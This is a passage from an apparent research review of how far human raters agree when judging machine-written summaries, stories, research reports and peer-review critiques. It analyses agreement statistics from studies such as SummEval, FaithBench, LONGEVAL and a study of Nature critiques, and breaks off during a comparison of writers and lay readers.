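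Checking for a new character is almost mechanical, because a rater only has to look back for the name. A missing reference is harder to judge. In one summary of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Gabriel's reputation as a shepherd makes it difficult for him to find work, but the summary doesn't explain why. Bathsheba then decides to manage "the farm", which the summary hasn't mentioned before. Only one of the three crowd workers marked each of these errors. The other two may have thought that a reader could fill the gap, or may have filled it themselves without noticing.

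Goyal and colleagues decided that both were real errors under their definition. They found that crowd workers usually marked real errors but missed many, so they combined all three workers' marks instead of keeping only the marks that several workers shared.

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) recruited 124 crowd workers to check short promotional "highlights" that a model had written from hotel descriptions. Two workers checked each of 496 highlights and marked any information that was incorrect, misleading or absent from the description. The two groups of workers agreed little about what to mark. On longer descriptions, F1 between them was 0.199 when a match required overlapping words and the same type of error, and 0.340 when overlapping words were enough. On shorter descriptions, it was 0.106 and 0.284.

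Staff who knew the hotel business reviewed 60 of the marks and found that 32 were on text with no actual error. The workers also had to pass attention checks, one of which used a highlight for a hotel in Dubai that mentioned views across the Hudson River. Only 24 per cent of them passed, although passing earned them a bonus.

Low agreement therefore had different causes in the two studies. Goyal and colleagues' raters mostly overlooked real errors, while many of the raters in the hotel study reported errors that did not exist. Combining all raters' marks helps when raters miss errors but does harm when they report false ones, and an agreement figure alone does not show which is happening.

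In the hotel data, false marks were more common on the longer descriptions, yet agreement was also higher there. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as an error when they could not quickly find it in the description. Two hurried workers may both miss a hard-to-find fact and mark the same words, so some of the extra agreement may have come from shared mistakes.

### Factual errors and borderline cases

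Whether a summary is faithful to its source seems easier to judge than whether it is coherent. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked 11 raters to judge faithfulness. Most of the raters were specialists in detecting hallucinations, which are statements that the source does not support. The collection contains 660 summaries by ten models. The researchers made it deliberately difficult by favouring summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

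Raters could label a span as an "unwanted" hallucination or use one of two borderline labels. "Benign" meant that the source did not support the statement but common sense or general knowledge did, so a reader would accept it. "Questionable" meant that whether the span was a hallucination might depend on whom you ask. Each summary received the worst label a rater gave to any part of it, or counted as consistent if the rater marked nothing.

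Alpha was 0.748 for the clear labels, consistent and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases also formed a third category. So the specialists agreed fairly well on which summaries were clearly good or bad, but not on which were borderline.

Even 0.748 overstates agreement, because raters had already discussed their disagreements. When they worked alone in the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues told raters to keep their original labels if they were confident, which should have limited conformity. They attribute the low first-round agreement to errors that even professionals miss. They had removed many sports passages after a pilot run because raters unfamiliar with European sports could not judge them.

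The final labels are at least regular enough for a model to predict. The detectors that Bao and colleagues tested reached at most 58 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries). *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a later model. The labels are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise, but a model could also score well by learning the raters' shared habits.

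Raters also disagree because their background knowledge differs. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss an article which mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Raters who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will consider this supported, while to others it will look invented.

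Ding and colleagues created a separate category for sentences that are true but need outside knowledge to verify, and required raters to cite a supporting web page. About 9 per cent of the 2,044 labelled sentences fell into this category. It is better defined than "benign" because raters don't have to guess what readers will welcome. But Ding and colleagues report no agreement coefficient, so it is unclear how much disagreement the new category removes.

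Ding and colleagues also reject some labels on which Bao and colleagues' raters were unanimous. One passage says only that the Booker Prize is in its 46th year, and a summary gives the year as 2014. The original raters all called this consistent, but Ding and colleagues count it as needing outside knowledge. In another passage, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which a summary describes as Syrian airspace. The original raters all called this unwanted, but Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous. The original raters seem right about the jet, since "its" most naturally refers to Turkey, but they probably overlooked the problem with the date.

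Ambiguity seems to be more common in summaries of meetings. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had professional linguists look for sentences that are faithful on one reasonable interpretation and unfaithful on another. The linguists found 131 such sentences among 770, or 17 per cent. The paper illustrates the problem with a news report in which parents rescue a boy from a pit. A summary says that the parents "jumped in". The report does not mention jumping, but it is a natural inference.

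Ding and colleagues called fewer than 1 per cent of their sentences ambiguous, a smaller share than Koupaee and colleagues found. The two studies used different texts, but much of the gap probably comes from their definitions. Koupaee and colleagues include unstated inferences and facts taken out of context, many of which Ding and colleagues would place in other categories. Ambiguity is also hard to agree on. Koupaee and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.73 for their labels, but only after two experts had reviewed the linguists' answers and made the final decisions.

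### Facts, coherence and omissions

The evidence doesn't support a simple ranking in which raters agree most about facts, less about coherence and least about omissions, partly because researchers define these categories differently. In *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) point out that SummEval's definition of consistency also includes whether a summary reproduces all the facts accurately, which a rater could read as a reason to penalize omissions. Another definition covers only the facts the summary states and excludes personal and social statements.

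Agreement also varies greatly within a single category. Goyal and colleagues' experts agreed almost perfectly about unintroduced characters but poorly about contradictions, though both count as coherence errors. A contradiction is arguably the more objective flaw, but a rater has to remember an earlier sentence to notice it. Raters seem to agree less when they have to search for the evidence or decide what a reader needs.

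Raters find factual errors mostly by searching the source. Once they have found the relevant sentence, they usually have little left to dispute except how much inference or background knowledge to allow. This would explain why discussion helped Bao and colleagues' raters so much, since one rater can show another the sentence.

Omissions involve both difficulties. None of these studies separately measures how far raters agree about what a summary leaves out, and agreement on missing references in Goyal and colleagues' study (an alpha of 0.25 among experts) is only a rough substitute. There is some evidence that raters overlook omissions. When Saunders and colleagues showed raters critiques written by a model, the number of critiques about missing information grew more than the number about inaccuracy. But most of the model's critiques were about missing information, so the larger increase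 may only reflect what the model suggested.

As with the Minecraft summary, whether an omission matters depends on the reader. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that raters often preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the highlights published with it. They examined 20 cases in which raters strongly preferred the opening sentences and found that the highlights omitted a key point in 13 of them. News sites often write highlights for people who have already seen the headline, which the raters had not, so an omission that didn't matter to a visitor to the site could be a serious flaw to a rater.

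## How far raters agree about essays, long answers and reviews of research

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 raters grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The raters were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers set no common standard because they wanted to see how educated people differ when they grade as they please. Every paper received at least five different grades out of a possible nine, and 94 per cent received at least seven.

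The spread of grades makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because it depends on the number of raters. With 53 raters, one eccentric can add a grade to the range, while a panel of three can give a paper at most three different grades. The median correlation between two raters is a better measure of agreement, but at 0.31 it is still low. Diederich and colleagues attribute more than half of the variation in grades to random error or to preferences peculiar to one rater.

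The raters did agree to some extent about which papers were good. If the typical correlation between two raters is 0.31, the average grade from all 53 would have a reliability of about 0.96, because individual quirks mostly cancel out. But Diederich and colleagues also found five "schools of thought" among the raters, which accounted for most of the systematic differences in their standards. A large panel drawn from only one of these schools could have produced equally stable but somewhat different average grades.

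### Craft tests for stories

A grade leaves raters free to decide what counts, so they might agree more if asked narrower questions. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight creative writing specialists what they look for in a short story and turned the answers into 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether the writer makes the fictional world believable to the senses. The researchers relied on experts, as Amabile did, but gave them criteria.

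Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. The experts were university teachers of creative writing, literary agents, and writers with a master's degree in fiction or poetry. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts read each story without knowing its source and justified every answer in writing.

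Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.41 across the tests, ranging from 0.27 for coherence and for the balance between scene and exposition to 0.66 for rhetorical complexity and for originality of theme. Experts agreed more on the number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend using the tests as a set.

Much of this agreement seems to come from the difference between the *New Yorker* stories and the models' stories. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85 per cent of the tests, and the models' stories passed between 9 and 30 per cent. On rhetorical complexity, the magazine's stories passed 89 per cent of the time, and the three models' stories 3, 6 and 11 per cent of the time. If two experts had known only each story's source and had answered at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 86 per cent of the stories, with a kappa of 0.65,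 close to the observed 0.66. The same calculation for all 14 tests gives an average kappa of about 0.40, compared with the observed 0.41.

The experts agreed that the professionals wrote better than the machines, but most tests give little evidence that they agreed about which of a model's stories had a particular weakness. Originality of theme is an exception, because their kappa was higher than the 0.43 that a story's source alone would produce. The correlation of 0.69 is open to the same doubt. Experts ranked the magazine's story first 89 per cent of the time, and that shared choice would raise the correlation even if they disagreed about the other stories.

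### Long answers

Language models can now search for sources and write long reports with citations. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked such reports on computer science questions, three at a time, and could declare ties. Four had a background in the subject, and the fifth was a mathematician who had judged computer science texts before. Two experts judged each of 600 pairs of reports, and they reached the same result for 55.0 per cent of the pairs.

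The experts chose among three possible results and achieved about 33% of the agreement possible beyond chance, less than the 46% that Stiennon and colleagues' researchers achieved on summaries.

Ties explain part of the shortfall. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that agreement rises to 82.9 per cent if such cases get half credit. Half credit can't produce that figure, because giving it to every disagreement would raise agreement from 55.0 per cent to only 77.5. If they actually gave full credit, the experts chose opposite winners in about 17 per cent of pairs, which is more encouraging than the 55.0 per cent agreement rate.

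Raters also look more reliable when the texts they compare differ more in quality, as with the *New Yorker* stories. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at three systems of clearly different quality, agreement was substantially higher. They list other studies of long answers in which people agreed 68 to 84 per cent of the time, but those studies compared fewer systems.

Experts also weighed the same criteria differently. In another part of the study, they rated each report on its relevance, its coverage of what they expected, and how well its citations supported its claims, then ranked the reports overall. One expert's rankings most closely followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether claims had support. Two such experts could accept the same critiques of two reports and still disagree about which report was better, much like the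 raters who split over the wedding dress summaries.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The experts judged different questions in this part of the study, 45 in total, so some of the apparent differences between experts may come from the questions. For the same reason, the study didn't measure how far two experts agree on a single criterion, such as relevance.

Experts' verdicts on relevance may not be very firm. Hwang and colleagues revisited cases where an expert and a model disagreed about whether a paragraph was relevant, and showed the expert the model's reasons. Experts insisted on their own answer only 15 to 17 per cent of the time, and otherwise switched to the model's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative. Experts who had written the question, on a topic they knew intimately, were more likely to call the difference subjective, while those judging questions close to their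 field were more likely to switch. Reading the model's explanation may have led some experts to abandon a correct answer, but verdicts that change this easily are weak ground truth.

People may agree more easily on what to check than on the result. For *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three members of the project team decided whether to keep, revise or remove each proposed criterion for judging research reports. They were unanimous in 93.0 per cent of cases. However, three people who each kept 97.6 per cent of the criteria at random would be unanimous just as often, and the paper does not report the share that the team members kept.

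Wu and colleagues also report that an automated evaluator agreed with a human reviewer on which of two reports was better in 86.25 per cent of cases. The same reviewer supplied all 80 preferences, so the figure doesn't measure agreement between people.

Asking whether an answer would work gives raters a more definite task than asking which answer is better. In *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers checked step-by-step instructions that language models had written for everyday goals. They compared each set with a reference version from a web page and listed its critical failures, meaning faults serious enough to stop a reader from reaching the goal. One set explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30 days the seller has to wait, after notifying the other owners, in case they want to buy it.

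In early pilots, alpha was 0.273. Many workers marked every departure from the reference as critical, or missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. Chang and colleagues rewrote the training material, added examples of differences that do not matter, and selected the three workers who did best in a qualification test. On 200 new sets of instructions, alpha for whether there was any critical failure rose to 0.593.

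The improvement reflects both better training and stricter selection, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The task was also unusually favourable to agreement, because the workers had a reference to compare with and Chang and colleagues had left out instructions that required specialist knowledge. Few people who judge an essay or a research report have either advantage.

### The place and type of a flaw

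When Chang and colleagues measured how far the same workers agreed on the location of the first critical failure, alpha fell to 0.307. The workers may still have agreed about what was wrong. If one worker overlooks an early failure, the two will name different first failures even if they agree about all the later ones.

Workers can also disagree about which step to blame for an omission. In the apartment example, the model's second step is to send the notification, its third is to have a notary prepare the sale agreement, and its fourth is to sign the transfer. The missing wait belongs somewhere between the second and fourth steps. One worker could reasonably blame the third step for coming too early, while another could blame the fourth because it makes the sale final.

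The copy-editors who marked faults for Shaib and colleagues agreed better on where the faults were. In news articles, the spans they marked overlapped by 64 to 80 per cent. Some of that overlap is due to chance, but it suggests that the editors often found fault with the same passages.

The editors agreed much less about what was wrong. When they met after a pilot round, they found that they had mostly disagreed about terms and procedure. Some had labelled every fault they saw, others only the most striking. They also disagreed about whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar. Three rounds of discussion did not solve the problem. The table shows how far the editors later agreed on which texts contained each type of fault.

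| Type of fault | Share of texts with the label | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 31% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | 33% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Too little information for the length | 49% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Poor coherence | 51% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Irrelevance | 69% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Unsuitable tone | 71% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Repetitive or formulaic structure | 75% | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Shaib and colleagues prefer AC1 and regard the labels in the first four rows as dependable. But AC1 falls steadily as the labels become more common, which suggests that the high values mainly reflect agreement that a fault was absent. Kappa is low for every type and nearly the same for factual errors as for irrelevance. The table is therefore weak evidence that editors recognise factual errors more consistently than padding.

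People can agree about qualities that are hard to put into words, so disagreement about a label such as "tone" doesn't necessarily arise because the label is hard to define. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied qualities of texts, such as a comic voice, that language models struggle to describe to each other. People agreed moderately or highly on 76 per cent of these qualities.

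Raters also have trouble with labels that overlap. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) classified critiques from reviews of papers rejected by NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In a pilot, five of the paper's co-authors sorted critiques by the kind of objection and could give each critique several labels. Alpha was 0.78 for objections about novelty, 0.52 for related work and 0.45 for insufficient evidence, but 0.18 for contradictory evidence and zero for clarity.

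Ou and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the disagreement. A reviewer who writes that it is "unclear" whether a method differs from an older one is questioning its novelty, so one rater labels the comment a clarity problem and another labels it a novelty problem. Raters also disagreed about when evidence was insufficient and when it was contradictory. Clearer definitions might well have resolved some of these cases.

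The raters also disagreed about where a critique applied. When they marked the passages in a review that disputed a paper's claims, F1 between raters was 0.52, with partial credit for similar passages. When they identified the claims that a given critique disputed, F1 was 0.46 with partial credit and 0.29 without. Reviewers do not always name the claim they object to, and some objections apply to several claims.

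### Verdicts on critiques

Ou and colleagues also had raters score how well founded each critique was on a scale from 1 to 5, which is the question that matters most for critique assistants. The paper's text gives an alpha of 0.18 for these ratings and 0.13 for ratings of how subjective each critique was. Its table swaps the two figures, but agreement was poor either way.

Ou and colleagues find the low alpha unsurprising because real reviewers disagree too. The pilot covered only five reviews, and a single rater labelled each critique in the main collection, so the result can't be checked on a larger sample. Raters who all think a critique is sound could also produce a low alpha on a five-point scale if they differ over whether it deserves a 4 or a 5.

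A much larger study had more mixed results. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 critiques of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The critiques came from the journals' own reviewers and three language models. Each scientist worked on papers in a field they knew. They had no training session beforehand and spent a total of 469 hours on the work.

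The scientists judged whether each critique was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether it offered enough evidence. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the critiques.

| Judgement | Critiques with two ratings | Splits | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
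| Is it correct? | 908 | 129 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How important is it? | 743 | 298 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 70 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists disagreed about correctness for roughly one critique in seven, about importance for two in five, and about evidence for one in eight. Kim and colleagues conclude that importance is the most subjective of the three.

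The high agreement on correctness comes almost entirely from critiques that both scientists accepted. The scientists rated importance only for critiques they considered correct, so the 743 in the second row are the ones both accepted. They split on another 129 of the 908, which leaves only 36 that both rejected. When one scientist called a critique incorrect, the other agreed just 36 per cent of the time. The problem of the lopsided batch therefore also appears in real data. A second expert is fairly likely to agree that a critique is correct, but usually won't agree that one is incorrect.

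Rejections were much more consistent for critiques written by models. The same subtraction can be done separately for each group.

| | Human reviewers' critiques | Models' critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists accept | 470 | 273 |
| Both reject | 11 | 25 |
| The scientists split | 87 | 42 |
| Chance that the second scientist confirms a rejection | 20% | 54% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Percentage agreement is similar in the two groups (85 and 88 per cent), so it does not show this difference. One likely reason for the difference is that the models had to state one claim and support it with quotations, which gives a scientist something definite to check, while human reviewers wrote more freely. One reviewer asked whether the authors would recommend certain other methods of calculation, and it is hard to say what would make such a question incorrect. The models may also have made more obvious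 mistakes. The scientists could easily recognise the models' critiques by their format, so a shared suspicion of machines could also have raised agreement.

These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to use experts to test a critique assistant, but even in the better group, a second expert would disagree with almost half of all rejections. A developer who relied on one scientist per critique would discard many that another scientist considers correct.

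The figures for importance need some care because scientists had three answers to choose from instead of two, which leaves more room to differ. Both scientists gave at least marginal significance to 583 of the 743 critiques, so they agreed at least 78 per cent of the time on whether a critique had any significance at all. Kappa is also slightly higher for importance than for correctness. Whether importance is the more subjective judgement therefore depends on which measure one trusts, but a label that changes with the scientist in two cases out of five is not much use in practice.

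Agreement looks far worse if one compares critiques that reviewers wrote independently. In Kim and colleagues' data, only 25.8 per cent of a human reviewer's critiques matched one in another human's review of the same paper. For 43.8 per cent, the other reviewer at least criticised the same part of the paper. A language model matched the critiques, and Kim and colleagues adjusted the results for its errors, which they estimated from 164 pairs that people had labelled.

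Raters probably overlooked the remaining three quarters or focused on other things, rather than rejecting them, since scientists who read the critiques considered most of them correct. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise so that they will notice different things. The contrast between 26 and 86 per cent is the clearest evidence so far that a rater's failure to mention a flaw is only weak evidence that the flaw isn't real.

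Kim and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The decisions alone don't show whether the committees noticed different flaws or noticed the same ones and disagreed about whether they were fatal.

### Which judgements agree best

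Raters seem to agree best when asked whether a specific critique is correct. They agree less well about where a flaw is, and often poorly about what type it is or how much it matters. This order is rough, because the studies used different texts and coefficients, and the wording of the question can change the order.

Shaib and colleagues' editors, a counterexample, hardly agreed on whether a text was "slop", yet most of the spans they marked overlapped. "Slop" does not name a particular fault, so each editor had to decide which faults, and how many, made a text slop. Chang and colleagues' workers answered a more precise question and agreed better on whether a failure existed than on where it was.

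In both direct comparisons, raters agreed more about where a flaw was than about what kind it was. The copy-editors mostly marked overlapping passages but disagreed about the kinds of fault a text contained, and Kim and colleagues' reviewers more often criticised the same part of a paper than made the same point about it. Part of this difference comes from how agreement is measured, since two people can criticise the same paragraph for different reasons. Agreement in Ou and colleagues' pilot ranged from 0.78 for novelty to zero for clarity, which suggests that agreement on type also depends heavily on how well the categories fit the material.

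Disagreement about severity is the hardest kind to identify, because raters often judge severity as part of another question. Chang and colleagues' early workers who flagged every departure from the reference may have seen the same differences as everyone else but set a lower threshold for "critical". An expert who ranks two reports also has to decide which flaws are worse. So some of the disagreement that researchers record as about whether a text is flawed is probably about how serious its flaws are. Kim and colleagues could tell the two apart only because they asked about correctness and importance separately.

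## Experts, crowd workers and the effect of training

Researchers usually call the people who judge texts for them either experts or crowd workers, but "expert" covers very different people. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reviews 44 papers that report human judgements of long summaries. The raters were graduate students or researchers in 13 of the papers and crowd workers in 9. Another 11 contain no details about the raters.

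### Who counts as an expert

The experts in Goyal and colleagues' study of coherence were three of its own authors, who had already published work on summarization. They had probably helped write the error definitions, which would make their near-perfect agreement on some errors less surprising.

Other teams use students or graduates. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) used three master's students experienced in summarizing opinions. The 36 "experts in writing" in *RAVEL* (2026) had at least a bachelor's degree, mostly in subjects such as literature or journalism, but seven came from engineering. Professional writers and teachers also serve as experts, as do subject specialists such as the scientists who judged critiques for Kim and colleagues.

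A summarization researcher has practice in classifying errors but may know no more than a crowd worker about the contents of a medical article. A doctor might catch a wrong dosage and ignore a clumsy paragraph. According to Dai and colleagues, in most work on news summaries "expert" means someone with experience in summarization or language processing, and the instructions for raters rely heavily on linguistic categories. They argue that the people who write and read summaries should be more involved, because the errors that help a developer diagnose a model are not always the ones that bother a reader.

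More expertise doesn't always increase agreement. Hwang and colleagues compared experts who judged questions close to their field with experts who judged questions they knew intimately. The second group agreed less with an automated judge about whether a report had cited enough support for its claims. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations about how much support a claim needs.

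### Two groups judge the same summaries

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five crowd workers and three experts scored the same summaries, which 16 models had written from 100 news articles. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance (the selection of important content). The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third an undergraduate thesis on it.

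When annotators worked alone, the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more (alpha of 0.49) than the experts did (0.41). But when Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero. A plot of the same data in *HaRiM+* (2022) shows no visible relation.

The table gives the average scores for three summaries of a news story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover.

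| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd workers | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Claims the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd workers | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Repeats itself ("camera camera camera") | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
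| | Crowd workers | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts scored the summary with the absurd claim 3 points lower for consistency than the well-written one. The crowd workers scored it only 0.4 points lower and rated it slightly more relevant.

The crowd workers' average scores for the last summary, which contains repetition, were lower than for the well-written summary by 0.6 for consistency, fluency and relevance, and by 0.4 for coherence. The workers seem to have noticed that something was wrong and marked the summary down for everything. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the workers mistook the repetition for a factual error, but also suspect that an overall impression influenced all four scores.

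*Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) found a similar pattern among crowd workers. Their scores for different qualities of debate arguments correlated at 0.83 to 0.96, while experts distinguished more between the qualities. Crowd workers like these might be able to tell a developer that a text is bad, but they would be poor judges of a critique that names a particular flaw.

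### Explaining the near-zero correlation

Random carelessness cannot explain the SummEval result, because it would also have lowered the crowd workers' agreement with each other. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater's scores, the average of five crowd workers' scores has a reliability of about 0.83, and the average of three experts' scores after their final round has a reliability of about 0.88. The two averages would correlate at about 0.85 if they measured the same quality.

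The narrow range of the experts' scores may be part of the explanation. For consistency, 14 of the 17 systems in the published results averaged above 4.6 out of 5, which leaves few differences between systems for anyone else's scores to match. But the experts' averages for coherence ranged from 2.3 to 4.2, so a narrow range can't be the full explanation.

The crowd workers may also have shared a standard different from the experts'. One summary of a football story ended by inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance and the crowd workers gave it 4.4. The crowd workers may have taken "relevance" to mean that the text stayed on the subject of football. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites evidence that workers on Mechanical Turk tend to judge a text's form more than its content.

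A clerical error could have the same effect. If the crowd workers' scores had been matched to the wrong summaries, the workers would still agree with each other, but their scores would no longer correlate with the experts'. Nothing in the paper points to such an error, though measuring agreement within each group could not reveal it.

The experts' agreement rose to 0.7127 only after a second round, in which they rechecked scores that differed by more than 2 points. If two of the experts were within a point of each other, only the third rechecked the score. Otherwise, all three did. They could see each other's scores, which Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge might pull scores towards the average, though they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

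A procedure like this can raise alpha a great deal by changing only a few scores, because alpha for numerical scores is based on squared differences. If three experts give a summary 5, 5 and 1, the squared differences between their scores add up to 32. If the third expert changes the 1 to a 4, the total falls to 2. The change may well correct an oversight, but alpha would rise just as much if the original 1 had been right.

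*HaRiM+* cites the improved agreement as a reason to trust the experts over the crowd workers. The manhole cover example is a better reason, because anyone who reads that summary can see what the experts saw.

### Errors with known answers

SummEval has no answer key, so it can't show in general which group judged better. Krishna and colleagues could measure this directly because they used planted errors. They took clauses from summaries of science fiction stories, changed half of them by adding a negation or swapping a name, and checked that the story no longer supported the altered clauses. Raters then judged whether each clause was faithful to the story.

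Crowd workers from Mechanical Turk answered correctly 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and their kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience answered correctly 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. If raters with these accuracies made their mistakes independently, and as often in one direction as the other, kappa would be about 0.06 for the crowd workers and 0.64 for the freelancers. Both observed values are a little higher, so some clauses probably misled several raters at once.

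The result is much stronger evidence for expertise than agreement alone would be, but it doesn't show which part of the freelancers' background mattered. The stories are about 5,000 words long, and reading one closely takes patience as well as skill. The freelancers earned at least 15 dollars an hour, whereas Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which rewards haste. Krishna and colleagues also tested nine freelancers and hired only the six who scored at least 85 per cent. If the 90 per cent describes only those six, the comparison overstates how well freelancers perform.

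The freelancers' comments suggest that careful reading mattered a lot. Most thought they had to read the whole story, and nearly all searched it for keywords. Krishna and colleagues found that highlighting the passages relevant to each clause did not improve accuracy, even when they picked the passages by hand. Accuracy was 93 per cent without highlights and 92 per cent with them.

The test also used planted errors, such as a swapped name, that are wrong whatever the reader wants from a summary. It therefore doesn't show whether freelancers are better judges of a confusing paragraph or a missing detail.

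### Judging clauses or whole summaries

Krishna and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring how faithful a summary is. In the coarse method, a rater gives the whole summary one score. In the fine method, a rater judges whether the source supports each clause, and the score is the share of clauses judged to be supported. Three raters judged each of 120 summaries by each method. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters' scores on a 100-point scale, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

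| Texts summarized | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging alone. A summary in the study has roughly 20 clauses, and an average of 20 answers varies less than a single answer does. Raters who tossed a coin for every clause would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 11, below the average of 14.0 for coarse ratings.

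Agreement on the individual clauses is more convincing. For the stories, kappa was 0.74 and all three raters gave the same answer for 82 per cent of clauses. For the biomedical articles, the figures were 0.53 and 74 per cent. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order, which suggests that they measure much the same thing.

The fine-grained method gives every clause equal weight, so a summary that gets a story's ending backwards in one clause loses no more than one that gets a minor character's job wrong. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that importance is hard to define consistently across subjects and readers.

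Small judgements also seem to suit crowd workers. In *Bringing Structure into Summaries* (2017), groups of five crowd workers rated the importance of pieces of information. Ratings from two separate runs correlated at 0.82, and the ratings were about as useful for scoring summaries as expert annotations. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019), crowd workers judged small units of content. Their scores came closer to experts' scores as the number of units grew, but the improvement levelled off at about 32 units per topic.

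### Crowd workers chosen for agreement

If most crowd workers are unreliable, researchers can try to find the few who aren't. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, started with 200 experienced workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers studied definitions and examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and answered yes-or-no questions about the qualities of three summaries. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with their own. Sixty-two workers failed a check for random answering, and only 26 made at most one mistake. These 26 qualified for a stamina test, which involved scoring 40 more summaries, and 12 finished it.

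Eight of the 12 then did a different task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. In the stamina task, where raters judged how well a summary captured the important points, the best kappa between two selected workers was 0.55. Three researchers who did the same task reached 0.268.

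Zhang and colleagues checked whether the selected workers were at least as good as the researchers by comparing the workers' typical scores with experts' scores on a sample of 50 questions from the final task. The correlation was 0.03, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65. The true correlation could therefore be strong in either direction, and the result doesn't establish that the workers judged badly.

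Zhang and colleagues also recruited workers through another service, CloudResearch. These workers' scores correlated significantly with the selected workers' scores, but at only 0.08 with the experts'. Scores from the language model GPT-4 correlated with the experts' at 0.83, so the experts' scores were probably not just noise. As in SummEval, the crowd workers may have shared an understanding of the task that differed from the experts'.

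The workers had matched the researchers' answers to pass the selection, but on different questions. A short yes-or-no test apparently didn't guarantee that they would read a five-point scale for shared information as the experts did. Zhang and colleagues recommend also checking correctness during selection, because their process ensures only agreement.

### Writers and lay readers

Experts and lay readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same literary prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, to imitate passages by 50 well-known authors. Three language models from 2024 received the same instructions and examples. The same 28 writers then compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. A group of 131 lay readers made the same comparisons.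 Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and a majority vote within each group decided its verdict.

| | Writers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the human passage when the AI worked from a prompt | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Preferred the AI passage after fine-tuning | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Kappa for writing quality and style | 0.41 to 0.67 | 0.07 to 0.22 |

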